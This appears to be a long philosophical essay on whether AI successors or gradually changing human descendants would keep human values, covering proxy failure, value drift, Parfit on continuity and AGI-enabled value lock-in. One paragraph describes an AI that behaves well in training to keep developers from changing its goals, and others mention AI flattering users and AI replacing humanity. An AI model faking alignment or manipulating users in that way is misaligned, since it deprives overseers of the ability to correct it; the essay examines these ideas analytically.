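Yudkowsky imagined minds that had almost all human values but lacked one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that did not care about feelings would make real discoveries but would not be conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky did not know whether this last kind was possible, because consciousness still confused him.

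He claimed that more than one error would be this damaging, but not that every error would. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would do the most harm to the future. It adds that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. On this view, successors could lack many human values and still build something worth having, provided they kept the most important ones.

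An intelligent machine might not find endless repetition boring or stupid. Yudkowsky thinks repetition is often efficient. A man who moves to a new town and wants only the best dinner might try twenty restaurants, pick one and eat there every night for the rest of his life. Most people would want a change long before that because evolution gave them a taste for novelty for its own sake, but a machine need not have that taste.

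In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the discussion that followed the essay, a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, roughly estimated the chances that other minds would share three human traits. For an evolved alien species, the chance was high for something like pleasure and pain, medium for a human-like wish for novelty, and low for a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser created by careless humans, it was medium for pleasure and pain and low for the other two. Posthuman descendants would begin with all three traits but might not keep them.

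### Why training might produce the wrong wants

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explained how such errors could arise. Developers strengthen the behaviour they prefer, but they do not write an AI's goals. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, compares their role to natural selection's rather than an engineer's. Many different wants could produce the same behaviour in training, and developers have little control over which ones the AI acquires. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that today's AIs are acquiring shallow drives a bit like a squirrel's. Burying nuts helps a squirrel survive the winter, but the squirrel can want to bury them without knowing anything about winter.

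The difference between a drive and its original function matters most when new options appear. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to nourishing food. Then chemists invented sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories, and people liked it anyway. *A lot of people want kids*, also from the supplement, argues that if AIs come to care about kindness the way people care about spreading their genes, they will eventually invent something that is to kindness what birth control is to reproduction. For example, an AI that had learned to seek users' thanks might one day prefer a billion simulated users who thanked it all day.

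Commentators disagree about how unpredictable such wants are. In comments on a repost of Hanson's reply to the book, Falk Lieder argued that the human cases were foreseeable. An animal with a limited brain needs quick detectors for useful things such as sugar, and a detector that checks only a few features will respond to any new substance that has them. He concluded that researchers could predict similar failures in AI systems and prevent some of them. Erich Grunewald answered that this might explain ice cream, but not peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism.

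Yudkowsky argued that knowing our ancestors' dietary needs would not have told anyone that people would like ice cream rather than, say, raw bear fat with honey and salt. *And it was surprisingly good* describes serving this bear fat mixture to about ten people. Of the six who filled in a survey, none rated it below 7 out of 10, and two preferred it to ice cream. Six responses are weak evidence, but they fit Lieder's view. It is much easier to predict that people will like fat, sugar and salt than to predict which dessert every supermarket will sell.

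In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds quite unlike ours, and that locking in the values of the 21st century would be dystopian. They expect AI successors to do badly even by this generous standard, because most possible minds would not want a universe with many kinds of mind in it.

Soares illustrated this with a parable in which an AI turns galaxy after galaxy into puppet shows that satisfy drives it learned in training. The puppets never repeat themselves, so the shows are complex, but nobody feels anything while performing or watching them. The parable is a good answer to Hanson's hope for a complex and interesting future, because it describes a future that is complex without anyone finding it interesting.

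### When a good proxy fails

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what someone wants, as sweetness once did for nourishment. If an AI pursues a proxy for human values, how good the result is depends on how closely the proxy tracks those values across the options available to the AI.

Suppose that the proxy score P and the true value V each follow a bell curve across all possible options, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the average. If they are jointly normal, meaning that they follow the standard two-variable version of the bell curve, and have a correlation of ρ, then the expected value of an option with proxy score p is:

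E(V | P = p) = ρ × p

Now suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the AI finds an option that scores 6 standard deviations above average on the proxy, as about one option in a billion does. Its expected true value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 standard deviations above average, and about 95% of the time the true value would lie between 4.5 and 6.3. The AI would probably miss the best option, but not by much. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the expected true value would be 3, and in both cases a harder search would raise it. So an imperfect proxy does not by itself imply fragility.

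The argument depends on the correlation between the proxy and value breaking down among extreme options. *An even deeper atheism*, by Carlsmith, gives a rough version of this step, known as "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. In the extremal version, the proxy tracks value among familiar options, but a powerful AI searches a far larger range, where the two are unrelated. The option with the highest score is then no better, on average, than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is worthless. Carlsmith does not think this is conclusive, because it leaves unexplained when and why the correlation would break down.

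Rare counterfeits could be enough to make the proxy fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one option in a million is a device that makes people report joy they do not feel. These counterfeits are worth no more than an average option, but their proxy scores vary three times as widely as those of genuine options.

| Proxy score | Expected value if all options are genuine | Share of counterfeits at this score | Expected value with counterfeits |
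|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | Almost none | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2% | 4.4 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 75% | 1.4 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 99.9% | 0.01 |

A developer who tested the proxy on 10,000 random options would almost certainly find no counterfeits, and would measure a correlation of about 0.9 either way. A weak AI could also use the proxy safely for years. It would ruin the future only once the AI could search well enough to find the counterfeits.

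Such a breakdown is most plausible when an AI can create options that did not exist during training, as chemists did with sucralose. An AI that designs new kinds of mind has many more chances to find an option that scores well on the proxy without serving the intended goal than one that chooses among existing medical treatments. A breakdown is also plausible when the proxy leaves out something that takes resources to provide, because the AI can then raise its score by spending those resources on something else.

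But an AI could value all the right things and only weight them slightly wrongly, which may lose far less value than leaving one out. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific kinds of small difference. Suppose that the worth of a future is the share of resources spent on enjoyment multiplied by the share spent on novelty. The best split is half and half, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An AI that splits resources 60 to 40 gets 0.24, a loss of only 4%. An AI that ignores novelty spends everything on enjoyment and gets zero.

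Yudkowsky sometimes suggests that the danger is more general. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if we had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by an AI that followed it would fall rapidly. That may be true of random changes to a computer file, since changing one byte can break a program, but it is less clear that training makes errors of this kind. An AI that learns from millions of human examples might more often give values the wrong weights, in which case Grace's doubt would be a serious problem for the argument.

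### Does the argument condemn every descendant?

Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky as early as 2009, when he asked in the discussion of the essay whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky because we judge it by the values it gave us. AI successors could say the same about the path that produced their values, so his reply does not show that those values would be worthless.

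On the day the book came out, Hanson objected that its argument also applies to human descendants. In his summary, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. They also claim that happy or otherwise valuable minds are rare, so any given process is unlikely to produce them. Hanson replies that our descendants will also change through selection and something like training, so by the same reasoning they too will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. He thinks an argument with this conclusion must contain a mistake.

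Some people had told him that the difference was speed, and others that an AI's desires are easier to reshape than a person's. He answered with his usual points about fast cultural change, lived time and human plasticity. He also doubted that joy is rare among minds, that nothing can be predicted from an AI's past training, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. He thought people might spend a long time watching how AIs behave and rewarding what they like.

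Hanson's summary may be unfair on the second point. A reader replied that Yudkowsky denies only that we can predict the details. Hanson answered that if developers could predict the broad features of an AI's values, they could make AIs with broad features they liked. That would be enough if the remaining errors were in how much weight the AI gave each value, but not if it lacked a value so familiar that nobody had thought to check for it, such as that somebody should be conscious.

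The most direct answer to Hanson is a comment under his post, apparently by Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that although most ways of putting iron together do not make an engine, a knowledgeable and well-meaning engineer can still improve one. Random changes to the blueprint, however, will certainly ruin it. In the same way, joy can last if joyful beings deliberately create other joyful beings. Hanson pointed out that the book had not discussed such knowledgeable changes, and asked whether they were easier to make in human descendants than in AIs.

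Yudkowsky's engine comparison supports Hanson's position more than it first appears to. If Garfinkel is right that no generation has really chosen the future, human values have changed mostly without anyone directing them, and by Yudkowsky's comparison, enough change of that kind should ruin them. But each human generation alters values that already work, while developers have to create them in an AI, although pretraining on human writing provides much of the material. The rarity of good values therefore counts against AI successors only to the extent that training resembles drawing a new set of values at random, and against posthuman descendants only once many undirected changes have accumulated.

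Another reader gave a reason to think that training does resemble resampling. A capable AI that knew it was in training might behave well whatever its goals were, to keep developers from changing them. Training would then barely shape those goals, and they could be nearly random. This depends on the AI becoming able to deceive its developers before they have shaped its values. If it acquired good values first, it might protect those instead.

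Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore value change in human descendants because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not want human values to stay as they are. In their supplement, they ask readers to imagine a society that had frozen its culture and morality thousands of years ago, with no possibility of learning. They clearly think some changes in values are improvements, so they should explain to Hanson which ones.

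### Humans as one another's paperclippers

Carlsmith asks whether the argument also applies to most people alive today. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in a machine that supplied pleasant but illusory experiences. These are two of the futures Yudkowsky described as worthless. If Carlsmith's friends would still want these futures after careful thought, Yudkowsky's argument implies that they are paperclippers relative to him.

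Carlsmith borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks that moral systems agree on ordinary cases because people designed them to fit the same judgements. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who put moral rules first can all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, religious morality might mean singing praises for ever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and a strict morality of rules might mean we all become libertarians. He compares the systems to railway lines around San Francisco that share a track through the city and then end in different towns.

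People can also differ this much even when they share most of their outlook. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike, but one would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which exact kind of pleasure to produce. A person's later self might also pursue a future she would now reject, since reading a book or falling in love could change what she wants.

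Carlsmith does not hold this extreme view, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. But anyone who agrees, and still thinks nearly all AIs would do no better than paperclips, has to explain why the argument applies to AIs but not to humans. If small differences between people leave most of the value intact, some differences between people and AIs might too.

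### What might set humans apart

One possible explanation is that people share bodies, genes and ways of thinking that no AI has. Carlsmith replies that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough, and the example of the two kinds of utilitarian suggests they may not be. The agreement among known societies about favours and property does little to show that they are enough, because it concerns ordinary cases, where Alexander expects agreement anyway. Soares has predicted that the first powerful AIs will be messy combinations of makeshift parts, whose final goals depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts, and Carlsmith notes that this description also fits human minds rather well.

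But shared biology probably protects people against the worst errors. Nearly everyone feels pain, gets bored and wants company, so most people start with all the main ingredients of human values and differ in how they weigh them. A few may reason their way to rejecting one, as Carlsmith's friends have done. In the example of enjoyment and novelty, that rejection would be disastrous if those people controlled everything, but most people's differences would do much less harm. Posthuman descendants would have this protection only until they edited an ingredient out.

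People's values might also converge if everyone thought carefully enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky's own account of AI makes it harder to defend. He argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals, so agents can reflect indefinitely and still settle on many different sets of goals. If that is true of AIs, it is presumably true of people too, except where they disagree because of factual mistakes.

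Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is more hopeful. Its starting point is that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the value we could achieve, but people often hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common. However, designers learn when a badly designed aeroplane crashes, whereas a civilisation with bad ideals may not find out that anything is wrong. Engineers also agree on what flying is, while people would first have to agree on what they were aiming for.

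Differences might matter less if people's wants saturate, meaning that beyond some point more resources add little. If each of the 8 billion people alive wanted a star system, they would need less than a tenth of the stars in the Milky Way. People could then use the rest for less selfish aims. Carlsmith finds this convenient too, and asks why developers could not make an AI's values saturate in the same way. Some selfish wants also never saturate. For example, a person who wants higher status than his neighbours will always need more than they have.

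Saturation also doesn't guarantee that the leftover resources will go to anything good. An agent that has had enough of one thing moves on to other things it wants, which helps the rest of us only if we value some of those things. In Soares's parable, one engineer remarks that humans would look monomaniacal to a machine that wanted only titanium cubes, because humans would never decide to spend a spare galaxy on cubes.

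The problem may be less anyone's values than letting a single agent pursue them without limit. In the table of counterfeits, an AI that stops at a proxy score of 5 does very well, while one with the same goal and more power destroys nearly everything. Carlsmith observes that people have never relied on having identical goals. They also rely on laws, rivals and limits on power, so they rarely find out what their neighbours would do with far more of it. A reader of his essay added that if it were bad for us whenever someone with different values gained power, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, and it does not seem to be.

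A balance of power, however, does more to protect people than to make the future valuable. A world of rival AIs that made staples, thumbtacks and paperclips would have no dictator, but Carlsmith doubts it would be much better than a world of paperclips alone. Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* imagines aliens who would love to murder humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but who find humans too powerful to attack. The humans would survive as long as they stayed strong, but the aliens would still use whatever they controlled for purposes that humans might find worthless.

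For some of the future to be good, someone who cares about good things needs enough power to protect them. If AIs became far more powerful than people, human values might have no such protector unless some of the AIs shared them. The same problem would arise if one emulated human copied and improved herself until nobody could resist her. She might be less likely than an AI to lack an important value, because she is human, but if she did lack one, nobody could stop her from building a future without it.

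## Changing values in small, endorsed steps

An emulated woman who rewrote her own mind in private would have nobody to object to the changes. Human values have usually changed more slowly, among parents, children and neighbours who could quarrel over each change. Many people who reject Hanson's comparison rely on this difference. They think that descendants who change little by little, with each generation's approval, would carry on what we care about, whereas AI systems that replaced us would end it. Their argument has five premises:

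1. Human descendants will acquire their values through a long series of small changes.
2. Each generation will endorse the change that leads to the next generation's values.
3. If every generation endorses the next change, the first generation would endorse the final result.
4. Values that the first generation would endorse after full information and careful thought are not alien to it.
5. AI successors would acquire their values without any such series of endorsements.

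If all five premises are true, human descendants will not be alien to us by the standard of reflective endorsement, but AI successors may be. The fourth premise states that standard. The first describes most of human history, though it would no longer hold if a government edited every embryo at once. The harder questions are what people endorse and whether endorsing each small step amounts to endorsing the whole change.

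### Aristotle and Gandhi

Carlsmith's example of Aristotle fits the argument. In the *Politics*, Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate. Suppose he had met Epictetus, who was born a slave nearly four centuries later and became a famous philosophy teacher. One such man might not have convinced Aristotle that he was wrong, but thousands of capable freed slaves should have. He already granted that critics of slavery had a point about people enslaved only because they were captured in war. Without his belief in natural slaves, the principles he already held would have required him to condemn slavery and see abolition as an improvement.

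But Aristotle would only have corrected a false belief about slaves, and his ultimate values might hardly have changed. Later generations can apply our values better than we do without coming to care about different things.

In Scott Alexander's example, Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he does not want anyone to die. Then someone offers him the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and more offers follow.

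Suppose that each version of Gandhi is content to become up to 5 points less reluctant, but no more than that. On a scale where the original Gandhi scores 100, he plans to stop after five pills, at 95. But the man who decides about the sixth pill scores 95, and he is content with anything down to 90. If *a* is Gandhi's present score and *b* is the score he would move to, the rule is:

*a* approves of *b* if *a* − *b* ≤ 5

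Gandhi at 100 approves of 95, and Gandhi at 95 approves of 90, but Gandhi at 100 does not approve of 90. Twenty rounds of five pills take him from 100 to 0 and earn him $100 million. Each version approved of the next, yet the first would have been horrified by the last. The third premise is therefore false, because approval of every step does not imply approval of the whole change.

A defender of the argument could reply that a fully informed Gandhi would foresee the slide and either refuse the first pill or find a way to bind himself. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. This reply saves the third premise by making endorsement much harder. A generation would have to approve of everything likely to follow from its next step, as well as the step itself. The first farmers could not have done that,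 and nobody today can do it for the next ten thousand years, so the second premise would be false instead.

### What makes a step a good one

Aristotle would have changed his mind for a reason, while the pills changed Gandhi chemically. Perhaps value survives a long series of steps when reasons, rather than other causes, produce them. But it is hard to explain how a reason could give anyone a new value. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she is only working out what she already valued, as Aristotle would have been. If it does not, it came from luck or outside influence, and she did not change herself.

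Callard's solution is aspiration, in which a person works towards a value she does not yet fully grasp. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher who builds on this idea, gives the example of Daniel, who falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks, struggles at first, and eventually loves jazz as much as the friend who took him does. His early reasons for listening might come partly from things he already cares about, such as his friend's company, and partly from a value he will understand only later. On Callard's account, the listener he is trying to become sets the standard for his efforts. Gandhi is not an aspirant, because he wants the money and does not suspect that he is missing something worthwhile about murder.

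However, aspiration can take people's values far from where they started. Philosophers often compare a person who revises her values to sailors who rebuild their boat at sea, plank by plank. Callard points out that the sailors need not replace each plank with a similar one, so they could turn a rowing boat into a warship or even an aeroplane without going ashore. Good reasons for each change would therefore be little comfort to someone who cared about the original values.

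Aspirants also depend on teachers and friends who already love what the aspirants are trying to love. A generation that wanted to edit its children's feelings would have no such guides. It could try the edits on volunteers and ask how they liked them, but their answers would be weak evidence, for a reason Paul (2014) explains in *Becoming a Vampire*. She imagines that all your friends have become vampires and urge you to join them. They say their lives are wonderful and no human could understand why. They now have the preferences of vampires, so you can infer little from their delight about whether the change is good by human preferences.

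Paul concludes that we should make such choices by asking whether we want to discover who we will become. A person may reasonably take that gamble with her own life, but parents who take it on behalf of all later generations risk much more. If the result is bad, those generations may never recognize it as bad.

Smaller steps do not remove this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* observes that love changes people gradually. Nobody becomes a different person by smiling at a stranger or having coffee with him, but after decades together a couple may live for things neither could have imagined at the start.

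Ammann proposes to judge how a value changes instead of the value that results. She contrasts Daniel with Elsa, who learns to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Daniel chose his change and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it, so it was legitimate, while Elsa's was not. Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps offering videos about it, falls in between. Nobody forces Finley to watch, but the company designed the system to make money and may be exploiting compulsive habits.

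Gandhi does surprisingly well on this test, because he takes each pill freely and can stop whenever he likes. But he gradually loses the wish to stop. A full account of legitimate change would have to protect that wish too, and Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point. The test can also rule out changes that most people would welcome, such as pressing a button to make everyone in the world peaceful, unless everyone affected could somehow take part in the change.

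The test is harder to apply between generations. Daniel changed himself, but a child whose values differ from her parents' may never have held theirs. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral rules. Diverting the boulder doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never existed. Similarly, the descendants whose values differ most from ours may not have given up any earlier values, so there may be nobody who consented to the change or resisted it.

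### Whose approval counts?

If consent cannot settle which changes are good, we have to judge them by someone's values. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes this problem within a single life. A woman deciding whether to become a parent expects that doing so would change her values, so she has to choose whether to consult her current values or the ones she would have later.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would give some weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this treats someone's future selves as if they were other people. The objection matters less here, since our descendants really are other people. But the choice also determines how many people will exist to judge it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 billion people alive today would hate a certain future, and that 10 trillion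 people would live in it and love it. If everyone counts equally, those who approve outnumber those who don't by a thousand to one. The result would be the same if the inhabitants were AI systems that loved paperclips.

One could instead refuse to give later selves any say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young Russian socialist who stands to inherit a fortune and fears he will lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as no longer existing. His caution is understandable, but he might be as wrong about socialism as Aristotle was about slavery, and his rule would prevent him from finding out.

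In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a standard based on an improved version of people's present values. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. By this standard Aristotle would oppose slavery, and Gandhi would forbid the sixth pill, assuming that knowing more left him as opposed to murder as before. Because the same standard applies to the whole series of changes, it avoids the weakness of approving each step separately.

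However, the extrapolation is itself a long series of changes. If a woman read every book ever written and thought about them for a thousand years, her conclusions might depend on which book she read first, and her original self might not accept them as her own. There may then be several answers to what she would want after reflection, with no further fact about which is right. The proposal works best where people's moral mistakes come from factual mistakes.

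### How much past change was reasoned?

Hanson's view that reasoning did little to change past values casts doubt on the second premise. The history of slavery gives his view some support. Aristotle reported that some of his contemporaries already called slavery unjust because it rested on force, more than two thousand years before most states abolished it. He also remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, which suggests that machinery might do more than philosophy to end slavery.

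Argument still helped. British campaigners spent about twenty years publishing evidence about slave ships and collecting petitions before Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Historians still dispute how much economic interests contributed to their success. The case fits the view that reasons can change values when circumstances allow people to act on those reasons, but can otherwise go unused for centuries.

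Even if a change began without reasoning, people might still endorse it. City life can make people tolerant of other religions simply because they get used to their neighbours. They may also learn that those neighbours are honest and kind, which is a good reason for tolerance. Carlsmith notes that the question of which kinds of change count as rational may not be purely factual. Hanson and his critics could therefore agree on every cause of a change and still disagree about whether people had reasoned their way to it.

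Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified ancient Greeks or hunter-gatherers would be by present-day values if they thought carefully about them. He seems right about slavery, since they held false beliefs about it. He is less clearly right about the decline of family duty, since they may have understood the facts and cared more about that duty than we do. Hanson's history gives good reason to doubt that each generation will endorse the values that follow, but weaker reason to think that past drift has mostly been for the worse.

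### Does continuity matter in itself?

People who accept these objections may still feel that gradual descendants would be "us" in a way that AI successors would not. Parfit questioned a similar feeling about individual survival. He argued that being destroyed and replaced by a replica with the same psychology is about as good as ordinary survival. Steuwer (2020) explains in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that, on Parfit's view, what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause.

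The lecture notes *Parfit on Identity and Continuity* define *connectedness* as having overlapping memories, and *continuity* as having a series of overlapping memories. If a woman of 80 remembers being 50, and at 50 she remembered being 20, she is continuous with her 20-year-old self. If she has since forgotten everything from that age, she is still continuous with that self but no longer connected to it by memory.

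Continuity persists however long the chain becomes, but connectedness fades, much as the original Gandhi's approval did. An unbroken line of descent could therefore end in people who share nothing with us that we value. Parfit was writing about single lives, and children do not inherit their parents' memories, so his view extends to generations only by analogy. But if the analogy holds, our concern for successors should depend on what they still share with us. An AI successor that loved friendship and music could then be closer to us than a distant human descendant who cared for neither. Parfit's phrase "whatever their cause" also supports Hanson's doubt that it matters whether successors come from parents or from metal and mathematics.

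People's sense of continuity may depend on what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Molouki and colleagues (2020), who asked people which changes would most alter who they are. Participants saw changes in morality and personality as the most drastic, and unwanted changes as more drastic than wanted ones. So a person who says wise, gentle posthumans would still be us may partly mean that she approves of them.

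### Two histories with the same ending

Imagine two histories that lead to identical beings in the year 3000, with the same thoughts, feelings and memories. In the first, people modified their children in a thousand small steps and argued over every one. In the second, engineers built the beings from scratch, and the beings succeeded humans who had no children. To leave violence aside, suppose the last humans in both histories died peacefully after happy lives.

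| Standard | Difference between the two histories after the year 3000 |
|---|---|
| Happiness | None |
| Welfare that includes having true beliefs | The engineered beings are worse off, because they remember ancestors they never had |
| What people want now | Anyone who wants her own family line to continue prefers the gradual history |
| Reflective endorsement | It depends on whether people who thought carefully would still care where the beings came from |

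The histories also differ before the year 3000, because the first contains many generations of modified people whose lives may have been good. It could therefore contain vastly more good lives, but that gives no extra value to the beings at the end.

Parfit's remark that "It is the effect which matters" suggests that the beings' origin is unimportant. He compared this to losing our eyes, which would be a much smaller loss if some other device let us see. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast this with cases where the cause does matter. Kind words from a friend mean one thing if she says them out of love and another if she only wants to spare your feelings. People who want the future to contain music or happiness care about it in the way we care about sight, so either history would satisfy them. People who want grandchildren care about it more in the way we care about a friend's affection.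 For them the second history is a real loss because of how the beings are related to us, though it does not make the beings' lives any worse.

The comparison also assumes that both processes reach the same end. This leaves out the main practical advantage of gradual change, which is that people may notice mistakes and reverse them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a thousand steps has a 1% chance of destroying a particular value, such as the love of friends. If nobody repairs the damage, the value's chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A sudden replacement with an even chance of preserving it would be far better. But if people notice and reverse 99% of the losses, the chance of survival rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The size of the steps therefore matters much less than the repairs, and people will repair a loss only while they still want the value back.

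Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, makes a related case for transformation over extinction. He is answering the critic Adam Kirsch, who sees two movements as leading to a world without us: transhumanism, which aims to improve the human condition through technology, and an environmental "antihumanism" that would welcome human extinction. Ćirković rejects the comparison because extinction, unlike transformation, prevents all further choices. He adds that new forms of life need not eliminate old ones, as bacteria still flourish some two billion years after more complex cells evolved. And if humans turned into posthumans who kept all human values and knowledge and added more, he would not say that humanity had disappeared.

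Ćirković's point about further choices is sound, but it helps less if the posthumans no longer want what we want, since they would choose by their own values. He also assumes what Hanson disputes when he describes posthumans who keep all human values. The biological examples show that old and new forms can live together, though the Neanderthals, for instance, vanished after modern humans spread across Europe. Little in Ćirković's case favours posthuman descendants over AI successors. He approvingly quotes Hanson's claim that future AIs are literally our descendants, and he thinks it nonsense to assume that a next step in evolution must exterminate us.

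### Could AI successors arrive by endorsed steps?

Nothing inherent in AI makes the fifth premise true. People could hand over responsibilities one at a time over several centuries. They might first let AI systems run a few hospitals, live with the results for years, and take the work back if patients suffered. The systems could learn from people as Daniel learned from his friend, and later systems could help decide what should change next. If the humans of each period endorsed what they saw, this history would have at least as good a claim to preserve our values as one in which parents edited their children without much thought.

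But a gradual handover to AI could, like Gandhi's pills, lead by acceptable steps to a result we would have rejected at the start. In Dean Ball's example, each firm has good reason to let AI replace its managers. AI might also change the people whose approval was supposed to keep it in check. If chatbots flattered their users for decades, those users might come to welcome a future their grandparents would have fought. By Ammann's test, their approval would count for little more than Elsa's love of jazz.

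Another problem is that AI systems may not endorse the way they are changed. Carlsmith notes that AI training today raises more serious worries about brainwashing than diverting the boulder from Sally to Bill does, because it does not look like creating a mind from scratch. Developers repeatedly alter a system that already exists. If it has values of its own, training that changes them without its agreement looks more like Elsa's cult than Daniel's jazz listening. The result might still be good by our standards, just as a child may grow up kind in a strict household, but developers could not claim that the system had endorsed the process that gave it those values.

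People also need time to decide whether they endorse a change in values. Parents usually live with a change for a couple of decades before their children are old enough to take it further, while AI developers can retrain a system in weeks. If people needed ten years of living with each step to judge it, a hundred steps would take a thousand years. A company whose rivals skipped the wait would be under great pressure to skip it too.

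## Civilisations that could stop their values from drifting

People would need that time even more if one of those steps turned out to be the last. Hanson's argument is strongest over very long periods, because a million years of drift could take any lineage far from where it started. But it depends on drift continuing. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation could keep the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can.

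Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, had already used a similar claim to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In his post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed it among the weakest parts of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had little to cite except informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper made the argument in much more detail.

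### Storing values in a machine

People now pass on their values mostly by raising children and writing things down. Children disagree with their parents, and no written rule covers every case, so later readers have to guess what its author would have wanted. A stored AGI would reduce the guessing, because people could ask it questions.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how this might work. A government that dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The government could store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places. It could also design all police and military robots to obey the constitution, to consult the AGI when the rules are unclear, and to stop anyone from building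 robots that would not obey.

The AGIs that do the daily work change as they learn, so the government reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. A clan of brain emulations could use its saved files in much the same way.

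The stored copies could last because computers can correct errors in them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AGI's weights take up a trillion bits, and that each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a year. Once a year, a computer compares the copies and resets each bit to the value that most of them have. An error then survives only if most of the copies have the same bit wrong in the same year. With three copies, the chance that this happens to a particular bit in a given year is about 3 × (1/1,000,000)², or 3 in a trillion.

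| Copies | Errors that survive the yearly check |
|---|---|
| 1 | A million a year |
| 3 | 3 a year |
| 5 | 1 every 100,000 years |
| 7 | 1 every 29 billion years |

Cells repair much of the damage to their DNA, but no animal can compare its genes with those of an ancestor from a million years ago. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a saboteur or a fault in the software that compares the copies could ruin all of them at once.

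### How long it could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claimed that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely. Engineers would have to be able to build AGI with the goals they intended, because error correction would preserve a wrong goal just as reliably as a right one. Most of the world's economic and military powers would also have to agree to set up the institution and give it enough power to defend itself.

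Keeping a government in power is much harder than keeping a file intact. A government with a constant risk of collapse would need to keep that risk below about one in 1.4 million per year to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No government in history has shown that it could do this.

MacAskill thinks leaders could reach such security gradually. If they can secure their power for 10 years, they can use that time to secure it for the next 20, and then for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first 10 years. If the risk halves in each new period, to 5% over the next 20 years and 2.5% over the 40 after that, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10% in every period, their chance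 of lasting 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, is 17%.

Values have never stopped changing, which seems to be evidence against such permanence. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows only that past change does not guarantee future change, so he still has to explain what would stabilise values. He argues that rulers have failed to control the future because they died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably stay loyal to their aims. Technology could remove all three limits. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

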